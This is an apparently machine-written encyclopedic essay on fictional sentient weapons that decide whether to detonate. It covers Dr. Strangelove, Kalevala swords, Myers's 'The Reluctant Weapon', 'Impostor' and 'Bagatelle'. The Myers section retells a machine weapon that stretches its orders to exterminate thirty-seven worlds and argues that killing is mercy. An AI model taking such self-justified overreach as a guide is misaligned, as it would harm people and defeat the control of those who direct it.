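# Sentient weapons in fiction that decide whether to detonate

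## What these stories are and where they come from

A sentient weapon in fiction is a weapon or military machine that the story presents as self-aware and able to reason about its own use. It may be a bomb, a missile, a tank, an armed robot or a computer that controls a country's missiles. Since the early 1950s, writers and filmmakers have told stories about such machines deciding whether to do what their makers built them to do. Philosophers often reserve the word "sentient" for the ability to feel, especially pain and pleasure. Science fiction uses it more loosely for anything that knows it exists and can think about its situation, which is the sense that fits these stories.

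Each of these stories involves something that was made as a weapon or for war, is aware of itself, and can make a decision that affects whether it is used. A robot butler who contemplates murder does not qualify, because nobody made it for war. A warship's computer that chats with the crew does not qualify either if it never has to choose whether to fire.

Theme Ontology, an online catalogue of story themes, has a narrower category called the *sentient bomb theme*. It requires an explosive device with a built-in artificial intelligence that is self-aware and matches humans at complex strategic decisions. This excludes tanks, robots and command computers. The entry lists four screen works, the earliest of which is the film *Dark Star* (1974). The bomb's decisions do not have to concern its own detonation, although most of the tension in these plots comes from that choice.

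### The doomsday machine, which cannot choose

The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy, is a famous fictional weapon of the Cold War, but it meets only one of the three conditions. In the screenplay, by Kubrick, Southern and George, an American general named Ripper loses his mind and sends 34 B-52 bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then tells the American president, Muffley, that the Soviets have built the machine. It has about fifty hydrogen bombs, each in the hundred-megaton range, jacketed in an invented substance called "cobalt thorium G". Their explosion would surround the Earth with a lethal radioactive cloud for ninety-three years. Dr. Strangelove, the president's director of weapons research, explains that cables connect the buried bombs to a bank of computers, and that a memory tape lists the circumstances in which they are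 to explode. They also explode if anyone tries to disarm them. The machine goes off after one bomber gets through to a target.

The Soviets built this machine for war, but it meets none of the other criteria. Its computers compare incoming readings with the tape and explode the bombs when the two match. The machine doesn't know it is a weapon and can't choose a different outcome, so nobody in the film talks to it. The characters plead only with each other. Muffley soothes the Soviet premier by telephone, and a British officer, Group Captain Mandrake, coaxes and flatters Ripper for the code that would recall the bombers, until Ripper shuts himself in the washroom and shoots himself.

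A persuasion scene, in which a character tries to argue the weapon out of using itself, needs a weapon that is aware and has a real decision to make. If the machine were aware but its wiring were unchanged, it would know that it was about to kill everyone and could only watch. That might make a good horror story, but arguing with the machine would be useless because no conclusion it reached could change what happened. If it could choose among outcomes without being aware, engineers could reprogram it or feed it better data, but they could not offer it a reason for sparing the world that it would recognise as a reason about itself.

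The film parodies an idea of Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. Kahn set it out in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He supposed that the United States could spend perhaps $10 billion to bury a device able to destroy all human life and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. The device would go off if five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. He also imagined a more ambitious version, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". Its computer would monitor world affairs, compare Soviet conduct with a published list of forbidden acts, and blow up the world at the first violation. This computer would have to interpret events, which is much harder than counting explosions, but it would have no control over what was on the list.

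Kahn drew doomsday machines as near-caricatures in order to reject them. According to the Hudson Institute, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A doomsday machine meets the first few criteria very well but fails the last. Kahn objected that if deterrence broke down, it would kill too many people, and too automatically, with no chance of "human intervention, control, and final decision". In sentient-weapon stories, the weapon itself makes that final decision.

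Strangelove regards the absence of a human decision as the whole merit of the design. Lindley (2009) explains why in *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, a teaching guide to the film. When each side can destroy the other, a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack gains little or nothing by striking back. Its enemy can see this in advance and may doubt the threat. Automatic retaliation removes that doubt by removing the person who might decide against it. By the same logic, a doomsday machine with a conscience would be a worse deterrent than one without, since an enemy could hope that it would relent. Weapon designers therefore have a reason, besides cost and difficulty, to leave out the ability to decide whether to detonate, which these stories depend on.

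### Operational autonomy and self-government

The word "autonomous" means something very different when applied to a weapon than when applied to a person. An autonomous weapon has operational autonomy, which is the ability to select and carry out actions without a human directing each one. When people call a person autonomous, they mean she is capable of self-government, the ability to examine one's own goals and accept, change or reject them.

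A homing missile has some operational autonomy. It senses its target, works out how far its course is off, moves its fins and repeats the cycle many times a second, and nobody on the ground approves each correction. *Dr. Strangelove* has a scene that shows the effect from the receiving end. A missile appears on a B-52's radar sixty miles off, at about three times the speed of sound. The pilots turn, the missile keeps closing; the crew jam its guidance, and it closes for another thirty miles before its track begins to bend. It explodes within a mile of the aircraft. (The film leaves open whether the steering equipment is in the missile or on the ground, but a missile that homes by itself would look the same from the cockpit.)

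That missile has no self-government. It can correct a mistake about where the bomber is, but it can't be mistaken about whether the bomber should be shot down, because it has no view on that. Better sensors, a longer list of permitted targets, or the ability to choose among them would not give it one. They would only let it do more in pursuit of a goal that somebody else has set.

Long before there were missiles, storytellers also imagined weapons that had opinions about their own use but could not move on their own.

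### Swords that answer back

The *Kalevala* is the Finnish national epic, which Elias Lönnrot assembled from traditional songs and published in 1835, then enlarged to fifty cantos, or runes, in 1849. One of its heroes, the violent and unlucky Kullervo, sleeps with a young woman and learns afterwards that she is his sister. She drowns herself. Kullervo goes to war against Untamo, who destroyed his people, and begs a sword from Ukko, the highest of the gods. He kills Untamo's whole tribe with it, then comes home to find that his family has died. He wanders with the last surviving dog to the place where he met his sister, and there he asks the sword if it wants to drink his blood.

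The sword works out what Kullervo intends and agrees. In John Martin Crawford's English translation (Standard Ebooks, *Rune XXXVI*), it asks why it should not drink the blood of a guilty man, "Since I feast upon the worthy, / Drink the life-blood of the righteous". He plants the hilt in the heather and throws himself on the point.

The sword is making a short argument that, having already killed people who deserved to live, it can have no objection to killing a man who does not. It knows what it has done and can tell guilt from innocence, but it treats its past killings as a precedent and shows no sign of thinking they might have been wrong. The poem also leaves unclear how much the reply matters, since Kullervo supplies all the force and might have gone ahead even if the sword had objected. Väinämöinen, the old singer who hears the news, blames Kullervo's upbringing and doesn't mention the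 sword.

Two runes later in the *Kalevala*, another sword refuses. The smith Ilmarinen, furious with his new bride, thinks of killing her. His sword understands him and objects that its maker did not forge it to slay women and the weak. Ilmarinen leaves the sword alone and turns his wife into a seagull by singing. This episode is close to the modern form because the weapon answers before the killing, which then does not happen. The sword also bases its refusal on the purpose for which it was made. In the next rune, a wooden boat treats its purpose as a reason to fight. It weeps on the shore because its builder promised that it would be a warship, and it has never been to battle.

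### What the Cold War added

Someone using a sword is present and can stop, but after a guided missile's launch there may be no person nearby when it is time to decide whether to detonate. A writer who wants a mind there has to put it in the weapon.

Nuclear missiles also shortened the time to decide. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, estimates that a long-range missile from Russia would reach the United States in around thirty minutes, and that one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Because officers must first detect the attack, assess it and reach the president, and the launch itself takes time, some analysts reckon that a president who wanted to fire before the warheads landed would have less than ten minutes to choose. This is the worst case, since submarines might survive a first strike and bombers can take off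 early, so a president may also wait. Still, a persuasion scene consists of debate, and Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said of the system, "It's not designed to debate the decision."

The third novelty was the problem of calling a weapon back. A recall order is an instruction to a weapon already launched or armed to stand down. It has to arrive, and the receiver has to believe it. Authentication establishes that an order is genuine and comes from someone entitled to give it. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US president identifies himself to the Pentagon with codes unique to him, reportedly printed on a card known as the "biscuit".

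The plot of *Dr. Strangelove* depends on authentication working exactly as designed. Once the bombers have their attack order, the crews switch their radios to a device called the CRM-114, which blocks every message that lacks a secret three-letter prefix. This keeps the enemy from sending false orders. Only General Ripper, who ordered the attack, knows the prefix, so the device also blocks the president's messages. The Air Force starts transmitting all 17,576 combinations, which General Turgidson expects to take two and a half days, but the planes are eighteen minutes from Soviet radar.

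Any such filter can accept a false order or reject a true one, and making it stricter against false orders tends to make it more likely to reject true ones. Lindley points out that the film's emergency plan combines two measures that are each sensible alone, letting lower commanders order retaliation if Washington is gone and shutting out false messages. Together they make Ripper's order almost impossible to reverse. No choice of code would fix another weakness, which is that the prefix proves only that the sender has the secret. Ripper is abusing his authority but has the prefix, and the president can't use his own authority without it.

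Even a genuine order doesn't prove that the receiver understands the situation. In Kubrick and colleagues' script for *Dr. Strangelove*, the B-52's commander, Major Kong, at first doubts the attack message and asks for confirmation, and one of his crew wonders whether it is a loyalty test. When the confirmation comes, Kong reasonably but wrongly concludes that Ripper would never have sent such an order unless the Russians had already struck Washington. Mandrake eventually guesses the code prefix, OPE, from the doodles on Ripper's notepad, and thirty bombers acknowledge the recall. A Soviet missile that exploded near Kong's aircraft has wrecked its radio, so he can't receive the recall that would have saved the Soviet Union.

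Bombers at least allow time for all this. *Nuclear Use Authority*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, states that nobody can recall or abort a nuclear-armed missile after launch. According to Lindley, Kubrick, the novelist Peter George and the strategist Thomas Schelling spent much time trying to start their war with missiles, but gave up because it would have begun too quickly for the scenes in the war room. A missile that can listen solves this plotting problem by giving the characters somebody to talk to after the launch. The weapon must also do the authentication itself, judging whether the voice on the radio is entitled to stop it and whether the war it was sent to fight is real.

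The main works, by date of first appearance:

- **1952:** "The Reluctant Weapon", a short story by Howard L. Myers about a weapon unwilling to do its work.
- **1953:** "Impostor", a short story by Philip K. Dick in which security officers accuse a man of being an enemy bomb.
- **From 1960:** Keith Laumer's stories about the Bolos, giant tanks that think.
- **1966:** *Colossus*, a novel by D. F. Jones, filmed in 1970, about a computer in control of American missiles.
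- **1973:** "Golem XIV" by Stanisław Lem, enlarged in 1981, the lectures of a computer built for the US military.
- **1974:** *Dark Star*, John Carpenter's film about a starship whose bombs can talk.
- **1976:** "Bagatelle", a short story by John Varley about a talking bomb in a city on the Moon.
- **1982:** *Life, the Universe and Everything*, a comic novel by Douglas Adams, with the military computer Hactar.
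- **1983:** *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into a computer that plans nuclear war.
- **1996:** "Dreadnought", a *Star Trek: Voyager* episode about a self-guided missile.
- **1999:** "Warhead", a later *Voyager* episode about an alien missile with a mind.
- **1999:** *The Iron Giant*, Brad Bird's animated film about a boy and an armed robot from space.
- **2010:** "Malak", a short story by Peter Watts about a military drone, a borderline case because the drone is not aware of itself.
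- **2013:** "The Day of the Doctor", a *Doctor Who* special with a weapon called the Moment.
- **2017:** *All Systems Red*, the first of Martha Wells's books about Murderbot, an armed security unit.

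## "The Reluctant Weapon" (1952): a conscience that turns out to be a fault

Howard L. Myers was twenty-two when the American magazine *Galaxy Science Fiction* printed his first story, *The Reluctant Weapon*, in December 1952. A line under the title described a live weapon as "all too apt to get qualms of conscience". The machine in the story already hates killing at the start and is later cured of this (Myers, 1952), whereas in the more familiar plot a machine built for war learns to hate killing and finally refuses to do it.

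The story's first paragraph reveals the cause of the weapon's conscience. About a billion years ago an alien force, the Zoz Horde, passed through this part of the galaxy destroying what it found. One of its weapons, Sentient Killer No. VT672, developed an "unexplained malfunction", and the Horde left it for the slave technicians following behind to repair. Then a rival empire wiped out the Zoz, and the slaves went home. The weapon stayed in the solar system it had failed to destroy, unrepaired and unaware that its makers were dead.

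### Looking for a reason to kill

When the story begins, the weapon has retired to a quiet valley of purple grass on the planet Hova. It is a glowing ball three feet across with a squat metal cylinder at its base, and it talks like a ham actor in a tragedy. Long ago it civilised the local species, the Hovans, and helped them build an empire, which now has thirty-seven worlds. It hoped they would deal with any threats themselves and leave it in peace.

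Their ruler, Tresqu the Wisest, nevertheless arrives to ask it to destroy humanity. His scientists experimented on humans for seven thousand years and then, worried by human technology, recommended "decontaminating" the Earth. The ship that went to do this crashed, and the humans stripped it of its important devices. Tresqu believes a single task force could still destroy humanity, but he has ordered a month's holiday to mark the anniversary of his reign and no task force is ready. He would rather use the weapon than interrupt the celebrations.

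The visitors then try to argue the weapon into using itself, which reverses the usual arrangement. The weapon asks whether humans are really vicious enough to wreck dozens of planets for revenge, and Tresqu assures it that they are. Wert, his Lord of War, thinks the humans will fight because they will know that the Hovans want to exterminate them. The weapon finds this a convincing argument for attacking the humans, even though it means they would be defending themselves. It then announces that its spirit won't bow even to the most reasonable of arguments and tells everyone to leave. Tresqu bows and, on his way out, hopes aloud that the war will never reach this peaceful valley, and the weapon calls him back at once.

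A threat to the Hovans did not move the weapon, but a hint about its own valley did. The critic Horton (2019), in *Forgotten Book*, calls it a "lazy superweapon", and this exchange supports him. But the weapon also complains of the bloodstains on its past, recites a parody of Hamlet ("To slay, or not to slay"), and regrets that the Zoz gave it no means of destroying itself, so laziness can't be the whole explanation.

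The weapon asks for the most ignoble human available, so that it can talk to him until his faults exasperate it and it learns to hate the whole species. It expects this to take three days. It asks for the worst human rather than a representative one because it has more or less decided that humans deserve to die and lacks only the hatred that would let it kill them.

The Hovans bring Jacob Absher, a farmer from the Smoky Mountains of Tennessee who has been their captive for five years. He chews an alien leaf in place of tobacco and is determined not to be frightened. When he asks the weapon to shoot a bird to show him how it works, it refuses because it doesn't kill for amusement. It crumbles a boulder instead, then questions him for hours about an ordinary day on his farm.

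These hours produce plenty of irritation but not the hatred the weapon wanted, so it looks for a different justification. Because Jacob has never mentioned an appreciation of beauty, it decides that creatures with such drab lives should welcome extinction, and that it can exterminate them "as an act of mercy". The argument is very bad. Jacob hasn't mentioned beauty because the weapon asked him about his chores. The Hovans picked him as the worst human they had, so the weapon could learn little about other people's lives from his. It also never asks him whether he regards his life as a burden. He doesn't, since he plainly misses his wife and children, and he threatens the weapon with atom bombs when he understands what it is planning.

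The weapon then explains that under the Zoz it could kill with "thoughtless joy", but now it can kill only when convinced that this is best for its own repose or for the health of the universe. This rule restrains the weapon less than it seems to. It requires a justification for every killing, but "the health of the universe" could cover almost anything, and the weapon alone judges whether a killing qualifies. It also finds indecision painful, which gives it a motive to accept weak justifications. Jacob replies with the commandment against killing, which doesn't depend on how worthwhile the victim's life is. The weapon mocks him for being superstitious and grows more pitying. Jacob concludes, correctly, that it will hold anything he says or does against him.

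### The insult that works as a repair

Jacob eventually enrages the weapon by talking about morals. He supposes that the Hovans live in sin and worship it as a false god, and the weapon angrily insists that it is only their guide. He bets that the Zoz live in adultery too. With great effort, the weapon tells him that killing in a fit of indignation does not suit its nature, and that the Zoz are noble, poetic beings who talk just as it does. Jacob replies that in that case they are "a bunch of phony show-offin' hypocrites". The ball turns black, the cylinder swings up to point at him, and a wave of hate knocks him unconscious.

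When he wakes, the weapon is white with joy and calls him "Master Technician". It explains that he has purged it of "the inhibition against joyful slaughter", which had blocked it for a billion years. His insults gave it a desire to kill strong enough to overcome the inhibition. At first it assumes that he is one of the Zoz's technicians and planned the insults as therapy. When he protests, it accepts that he meant every word and that the repair was a coincidence.

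The weapon's scruples have stopped working, though it has found no flaw in them and no argument that killing is acceptable. It now calls itself sane because it does what the Zoz built it to do. This sanity took over in time to save Jacob's life, so he was in most danger from the weapon while it still had its conscience. It had wanted to learn hatred so that it could kill humans, but it can now kill without hating anyone and has no particular interest in humans.

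Jacob offers to do whatever the weapon wants if it leaves the people of Earth alone. The weapon finds this touching but pointless. It says that its masters aim it as he would aim a rifle and that it seldom kills except at their direction, so Earth is safe until somebody aims it, or another weapon like it, at Earth.

Two days later Tresqu returns, and the weapon asks him to call his whole crew out of the ship. It laughs, and they all fall dead. The weapon takes the ship and teaches Jacob to fly it, because the controls are awkward for a machine without hands. From orbit, Jacob wonders why the weapon didn't choose a trained Hovan pilot. Then he sees a black swath spreading across the planet.

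When the weapon comes back on board, it cheerfully tells him that thirty-six worlds remain. The Zoz had ordered it to make this one solar system lifeless. While it was broken and wanted peace, it helped the Hovans, and so helped the system's life spread to other stars. It now decides that the order must cover those worlds too, so its earlier help has multiplied the number of planets it burns. Even this obedient machine has to interpret its instructions, and it chooses the interpretation that requires the most killing.

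Jacob is horrified and tries to stop it. The weapon reminds him that the Hovans were his enemies and that he himself called them soulless and adulterous. A few days earlier it could not kill without a reason, but now it tells him that it reasons with him for its own amusement.

After several weeks all thirty-seven worlds are dead, and Jacob begs to go home. He suggests that plenty of young pilots on Earth would love the job. The weapon considers this, but Earth is still arming against an empire that no longer exists and would shoot down the ship on sight, and then it would have to wait while the humans built another. So it makes Jacob fly out of the Milky Way in search of the Zoz, whom it longs to serve again, and in the last line Myers remarks that they may still be going. (Other writers later built whole stories on weapons that obey an order whose war is over.)

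Earth survives because no order names it and a visit would be inconvenient, not because the weapon is merciful. The weapon appeals to mercy only once, as its excuse for killing everyone there.

The expectation that a weapon with a conscience will improve is strong enough to distort accounts of the plot. The weapon never comes to realise the futility of blind destruction or forms a bond with Jacob, but the automatically generated summary on Project Gutenberg's catalogue page for *The Reluctant Weapon* describes both.

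### What an accidental conscience is worth

The weapon calls its own reluctance a malfunction, but a reader doesn't have to agree, because a thing malfunctions only in relation to what somebody wanted from it. The Zoz wanted a killer, so for them the fault spoiled a piece of equipment, but the Hovans owed their entire history to that fault. The publisher's blurb for Myers's *The Creatures of Man* (2003), the collection that brought the story back into print, mentions a "slight malfunction", which is how the Zoz would have seen it.

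On this reading, a conscience is no less valuable for having arisen by accident. Suppose one violent man gives up violence after a head injury and another after years of reflection. Their neighbours are equally safe from both for as long as the change lasts, and beating people up is wrong however each man came to notice it. The weapon even shows some capacity for self-government. It questions the motives behind its own thoughts and wonders whether it is quibbling to escape an unwelcome duty, which the repaired weapon never does.

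The weapon's conscience was a poor one. The fault took away its pleasure in killing and made it look for reasons, but left its other attitudes alone. It still admired the Zoz and despised lesser creatures. The Zoz had also given it a love of beauty to fill its leisure hours, and it judged human lives worthless by that standard. The argument for killing humanity out of kindness therefore relied on a part of its mind that was working as designed.

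Myers also leaves it unclear whether the weapon ever wanted to keep its scruples. Before the repair it asks for peace, or failing that for death. Afterwards it says it had long ago given up hope of a cure. Perhaps it always wanted to be a proper weapon again, or perhaps the repair changed how it sees its past. Either way, it treats its reluctance mainly as a source of pain and looks for a way around it. A being that thought killing was wrong would not have wanted lessons in hatred. The story doesn't refute the general claim about accidental consciences, but its weapon is a weak example of one.

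The story is much harsher about whether anyone should have relied on the weapon's restraint. No character knows why the weapon stopped killing, so none can know what might make it start again. Tresqu takes its reluctance for a gentle temperament that he can manage with flattery. He doesn't know that the Zoz's order against his own solar system still stands, or that only the fault keeps the weapon from carrying it out. He then supplies the human for an exercise whose stated aim is to make the weapon angry enough to kill.

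A safeguard is deliberately built into a machine by a designer who knows roughly what it should stop and can test it. Nobody tested this inhibition, and a careful engineer would probably not have guessed that a remark about the makers' hypocrisy could break it. It lasted a billion years, longer than any deliberate safeguard has, so it did give some protection. But the Hovans had no second barrier and no warning that the first was about to fail.

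An episode of the British television series *Doctor Who*, "Into the Dalek" (2014), uses a similar idea. The Daleks are a race of armoured killers, and the Doctor's party enters the body of a damaged one that has turned good. According to the magazine Paste, it had watched the birth of a star and concluded that the Daleks' attempt to destroy life was futile because life would always go on. The party mends a radiation leak, and the Dalek begins exterminating people again. Kinnear (2014), in *TV review*, labels the theme "morality as malfunction". This Dalek had a reason for its change of heart, which Myers never gives his weapon, and that makes its conscience look more like an insight than a breakdown, even though a routine repair removed it.

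### Myers and the story's reception

Myers published no more fiction for fifteen years. Eric Flint and Guy Gordon, who edited the 2003 collection, admit in Baen Books' *Preface* that they don't know why. Myers returned in 1967, often under the pen name Verge Foray, and wrote quickly until a heart attack killed him in 1971, at forty-one. The editors think he was about to become a major author. Horton doubts it and finds Myers's prose pedestrian, but ranks "The Reluctant Weapon" among the best stories in the book. Matthew Wuertz, reviewing the original magazine in Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, December 1952*, liked the story's humour and characters. Neither reviewer discusses the weapon's conscience.

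Author Wars' *The Reluctant Weapon* lists no editions between the American and British issues of *Galaxy* and the 2003 collection. Because the story was so hard to find for half a century, it probably had little direct influence on later writers who wrote about weapons that reconsider whether to attack.

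## "Impostor" (1953) and "Bagatelle" (1976): bombs with human minds

Myers's weapon knows what it is and has had a billion years to brood on it. Six months after *Galaxy* printed that story, *Astounding* published Philip K. Dick's "Impostor", about a weapon that believes it is a man. The website Philip K. Dick Fans quotes Dick as calling it his first story on the question "Am I a human? Or am I just programmed to believe I am human?" John Varley's "Bagatelle" reverses the premise with a bomb that contains the brain of a man who is delighted to have become a machine.

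### The man who turns out to be the bomb

In "Impostor", Earth is at war with invaders from Alpha Centauri. Spence Olham works on the Project, which is developing a weapon against them. Major Peters, a security officer, arrests him with the help of Olham's colleague Nelson. Peters believes that the aliens have sent a robot to kill Olham, take his place and carry a bomb into the Project. The robot would have Olham's appearance and memories and would not know that it was a robot. A spoken phrase would set off the bomb. The two men take Olham to the Moon to destroy him.

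Olham protests that he is himself, but he has no good way to show it. He remembers his marriage and his work, but a perfect copy would remember them too. He needs evidence that would look different if he were the robot, and there is none in his own mind.

Olham escapes, returns to Earth and finds security men waiting at his house. The robot's ship was damaged and crashed outside the city, and he reasons that if the crash destroyed the robot before it could reach him, its remains should still be there. Peters's men catch up with him at the wreck, where they find a body. Peters takes it for the robot and a piece of metal in its chest for the bomb, which briefly clears Olham's name.

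Nelson looks more closely and finds that the metal is a knife with blood on it. The robot survived the crash and stabbed the real Olham, whose body they have found. Both sides should have expected a wrecked ship with a body beside it, so the discovery couldn't show who was right until somebody examined the body. Olham starts to say that if this is Olham, he himself must be something else. The bomb explodes before he can finish, and in the last line the blast is visible all the way to Alpha Centauri.

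### Why learning the truth sets it off

*Imposter* (2017), a blog post about the story, describes the trigger as a code phrase, which fits the ending, in which the bomb explodes partway through a sentence. On this reading, the detonator responds to words rather than knowledge, though hardly anybody would say these words about himself unless he had just found out that he was not who he thought he was. When Peters told Olham that he was a robot, the bomb didn't explode, because Olham didn't believe it and had no reason to say it himself.

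In principle, Olham could have realized the truth without speaking and lived. But nobody had told him which phrase to avoid, and he was unlikely to choose his words carefully while looking at what seemed to be his own corpse.

Dick doesn't explain why the aliens picked this phrase, but a plausible reason is that a robot that knew the truth would be useless to them. They gave it Olham's loyalties along with his memories, so it would want to protect the Project and might surrender or get as far away as it could. The bomb goes off at the first moment when its mind could knowingly decide against exploding. Self-knowledge triggers the weapon in "Impostor", whereas the bomb in *Dark Star* becomes harder to set off once it starts to question what it can know.

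The robot's mind serves as a disguise. Olham has a human being's memories, wishes and fears, which help to get the bomb past the guards. He is self-aware, unlike the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, but he wrongly believes he is human and never gets to decide whether to detonate.

Olham does make one decision that matters: he goes back to Earth. His certainty that he is human is weak evidence, since the robot would feel equally certain, and the bomb is powerful enough that even a one-in-a-hundred chance of carrying it among other people is a serious risk. Staying on the Moon would probably have meant letting Peters kill him, which is a lot to ask of a man who is sure he is innocent. But somebody who took the accusation seriously could have limited the damage without ever learning whether it was true.

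The American novelist Norman Spinrad, in his introduction to *The Complete Stories of Philip K. Dick Vol. 3* (1987), argues that empathy ultimately separates humans from machines in these early stories. He also thinks that Dick, writing at the height of Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists, was protesting against the obsession with security. "Impostor" fits neither claim well. Olham's feelings don't reveal that he is a machine, and Peters can't find out by seeing whether he loves his wife. Peters is also right that Olham is a bomb. His readiness to kill a man without a trial is frightening, but a more scrupulous officer might have let the bomb reach Olham's workplace.

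### A bomb that announces itself

"Bagatelle" takes place in New Dresden, an underground city on the Moon. A metal cylinder on wheels stands outside a flower shop in a shopping street and tells passers-by, "I am a bomb," and that it will explode in four hours, five minutes and seventeen seconds with the force of fifty thousand tons of TNT. When it runs out of things to say, it sings. According to Author Wars' *Bagatelle*, the story first appeared in *Galaxy* in October 1976 and received a Locus Poll nomination. In his introduction to the story in Subterranean Press' *Good-Bye Robinson Crusoe and Other Stories*, Varley calls the threat in it the worst that his recurring heroine, Anna-Louise Bach, ever faced.

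Bach, the city's chief of police, has no experience with nuclear bombs. She fetches Roger Birkson, a bomb-disposal expert from Earth who is on holiday nearby and arrives in golf clothes with his putter. In Barnes & Noble's text of *Picnic On Nearside*, his first advice is to stop the evacuation. He expects panic to kill or injure hundreds of people and the evacuation to save a few thousand at most. He adds that if the bomb goes off, nobody will be alive to question Bach's judgement.

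Birkson recognises the bomb as a cyborg because one of the same design went off in Johannesburg three years earlier. When he admires its casing and remarks on how fast it can react, the bomb replies that this was an unexpected benefit of becoming a bomb, which confirms that it used to be a person. Birkson also guesses that anyone who sets such an exact time may have chosen the moment of his birth. The city's computers search the birth records, and the police contact everyone who fits except three people. Birkson tries the name Hans, and the bomb asks how he knew.

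Hans Leiter was a lonely repairman in a foundry. After a roller crushed his leg, he found that his artificial one didn't hurt when he knocked it, so he kept it even when a cloned replacement was ready. He withdrew further from people and talked to the stamping press and the water cooler. He tried to get rid of his emotions and couldn't. When he heard of a place that would turn him into a cyborg and remove them, he eagerly accepted. All that remains of his body is his brain and nervous system, in a lead flask inside the bomb.

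### What Hans wants

Birkson asks Hans if he is a Luddite. Hans is shocked, because he loves machines. He thinks people are the least efficient parts of the great machine that is New Dresden, and he wanted to become the best machine he could, which he believes is an atomic bomb.

Bach makes the only serious attempt at persuasion. She asks Hans whether he knows how many machines he will destroy, including the social machine he has been praising. He struggles to answer, and she feels her first hope. Then he says that she is thinking like an organism, and that damage to a machine is "simply something to be repaired". This reply is weak, especially from a repairman, because a bomb that size would leave very little of the city to repair and would probably kill anyone who might do the work. It is also strange that Hans, who admires efficiency, has chosen to become a machine that destroys itself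 the first time it works.

Bach never gets to press any of this, because Birkson interrupts and suggests to Hans that the atomic bomb is the end point of all mechanical thinking, which pleases Hans very much. Bach can't tell which of them is crazier, but Birkson wants to keep Hans happy and distracted, rather than change his mind, while Bach's officers set up an industrial X-ray machine on the floor below.

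When Hans admits that it is his birthday, Birkson makes the police sing to him and smashes the flower shop's window with his putter. Hans objects that the shop is private property. The objection is absurd, since he plans to destroy the whole city, but it shows that he still respects other people's belongings. A negotiator trying to persuade him might have started there. Birkson says that Hans will soon do much worse, and Hans agrees and finds the destruction thrilling. The noise provides cover for the X-ray.

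For the next distraction, Birkson has the street's lights turned off, and officers bring five hundred birthday cakes with burning candles. Hans sings along and has never had so much fun. He became a bomb to escape his feelings, but in one afternoon he has felt pride, shyness, fear and delight.

The X-ray shows what Birkson thinks is the cable from Hans's brain to the detonator. He plans to cut it with a laser, which would remove Hans's "volitional control", and then use the remaining hour to open the casing and disarm the bomb by hand. Another expert is less sure that it is the right cable. The laser crew fire up through the rock and pierce the bomb in less than a tenth of a second. Sparks fly, something slides, and there is a muffled thud.

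Bach is still alive and assumes the danger is over. Then she sees that Birkson, who has lived through twenty-one earlier countdowns, has gone grey, and she has to ease him to the floor. He had just told her that the bomb resembles the one used at Hiroshima, in which an explosive charge drives one piece of uranium into another. That would sound roughly like a slide and a thud, so he has probably heard the bomb fire and fail. If so, the plan very nearly killed everyone, and New Dresden survived partly by luck.

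### Whether the mind could have decided otherwise

A bomb with a human mind might refuse to explode. Dick's aliens give the mind no control over the trigger, so although Olham would almost certainly have refused, his refusal would have made no difference. The people who built Hans into his bomb let him control the trigger and rely on having found someone who wants to detonate. One of Bach's experts notices that they didn't protect the casing against intruders, since Hans could detonate before anyone got close.

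Hans could therefore have decided otherwise, at least in the sense that matters to Bach. The bomb also has a timer, and Varley doesn't make clear whether Hans could stop it. But Hans could have let in the technicians, who expected to need less than an hour. He didn't because he wanted to explode. That wish came from his loneliness and injury, but he could defend it, hesitate over it and be embarrassed about it, which shows some capacity for self-government, even though he uses it badly.

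Hans can choose whether to destroy the city, with one possible exception. When Bach asks him who operated on him, Birkson cuts her off with a joke about honour. He later tells her that Hans will have a block against answering, which might even set off the bomb if he tried. If Birkson is right, Hans, like Olham, could set off the bomb without choosing to, by saying the wrong thing about where he came from.

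### Is Hans only a suicide bomber?

Hans may not belong among sentient weapons. On Science Fiction & Fantasy Stack Exchange (2012), a user was trying to identify a half-remembered story about a talking bomb. In a January 2012 comment, Loren Pechtel pointed out that the mind was human and the bomb was an ordinary uranium device, which made it "a future-tech version of a suicide bomber". The user reread the story and agreed.

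This is correct as a description of Hans's mind. No engineer designed it, and he chose the purpose it now serves. "Bagatelle" therefore tells us little about whether a manufactured mind can reject the purpose its makers gave it. This objection doesn't apply to "Impostor", because the aliens made Olham's mind, even though they copied it from a man. Unlike an ordinary suicide bomber, Hans can't take the bomb off and go home, but this affects his prospects more than his responsibility.

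"Bagatelle" is still useful for thinking about how to bargain with a weapon that has reasons, because bargaining depends on what the weapon wants and can do, not on who made its mind. Hans's reasons make him predictable. He could explode in three milliseconds, but he wants to do it at the moment of his birth, so the police have hours to work. He also wants someone to understand him, so he lets Birkson come closer and closer. A simple device that exploded whenever anyone crossed the barrier would have been harder to deal with.

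Hans has reasons, but he is still hard to bargain with because the police have nothing to offer him. He wants to explode, and he demands no money, prisoners or change in the law. Birkson thinks the people behind him are sending a warning and don't much expect him to succeed. They may have demands, but they haven't identified themselves, and even if Bach found them, nobody in the story knows of a recall order they could send.

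Bach had begun to find a flaw in Hans's reasons, which was all she would have needed to persuade him without making any concession. Birkson may have been right not to risk the city on persuasion. A man who has given up his body to become a bomb has a strong motive to reject any argument that he made a mistake, and Birkson says that after so much trouble Hans won't want to be a dud. But Birkson's method also has a drawback. It works because Hans believes he has made a friend, and the next cyborg to hear about New Dresden would have good reason to distrust anyone who admired its casing.

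## Dark Star (1974): a bomb argued into doubt

In "Bagatelle", Birkson keeps the bomb talking while other people get ready to cut its wiring. The crew in *Dark Star* have no such plan, so one of them has to talk the bomb out of detonating, and his success lasts only a few minutes.

John Carpenter and Dan O'Bannon began the film in 1970 as students at the University of Southern California. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Dark Star*, it was a 45-minute film made for $6,000 until the producer Jack H. Harris paid for new footage. The feature runs 83 minutes and cost about $60,000 in all. Carpenter directed, and O'Bannon played Sergeant Pinback and voiced the bombs. They later quarrelled over who had contributed what, but the *Dark Star* page of the American film channel TCM quotes the critic Robert Cumbow's finding that accounts generally credit O'Bannon with the talking bomb.

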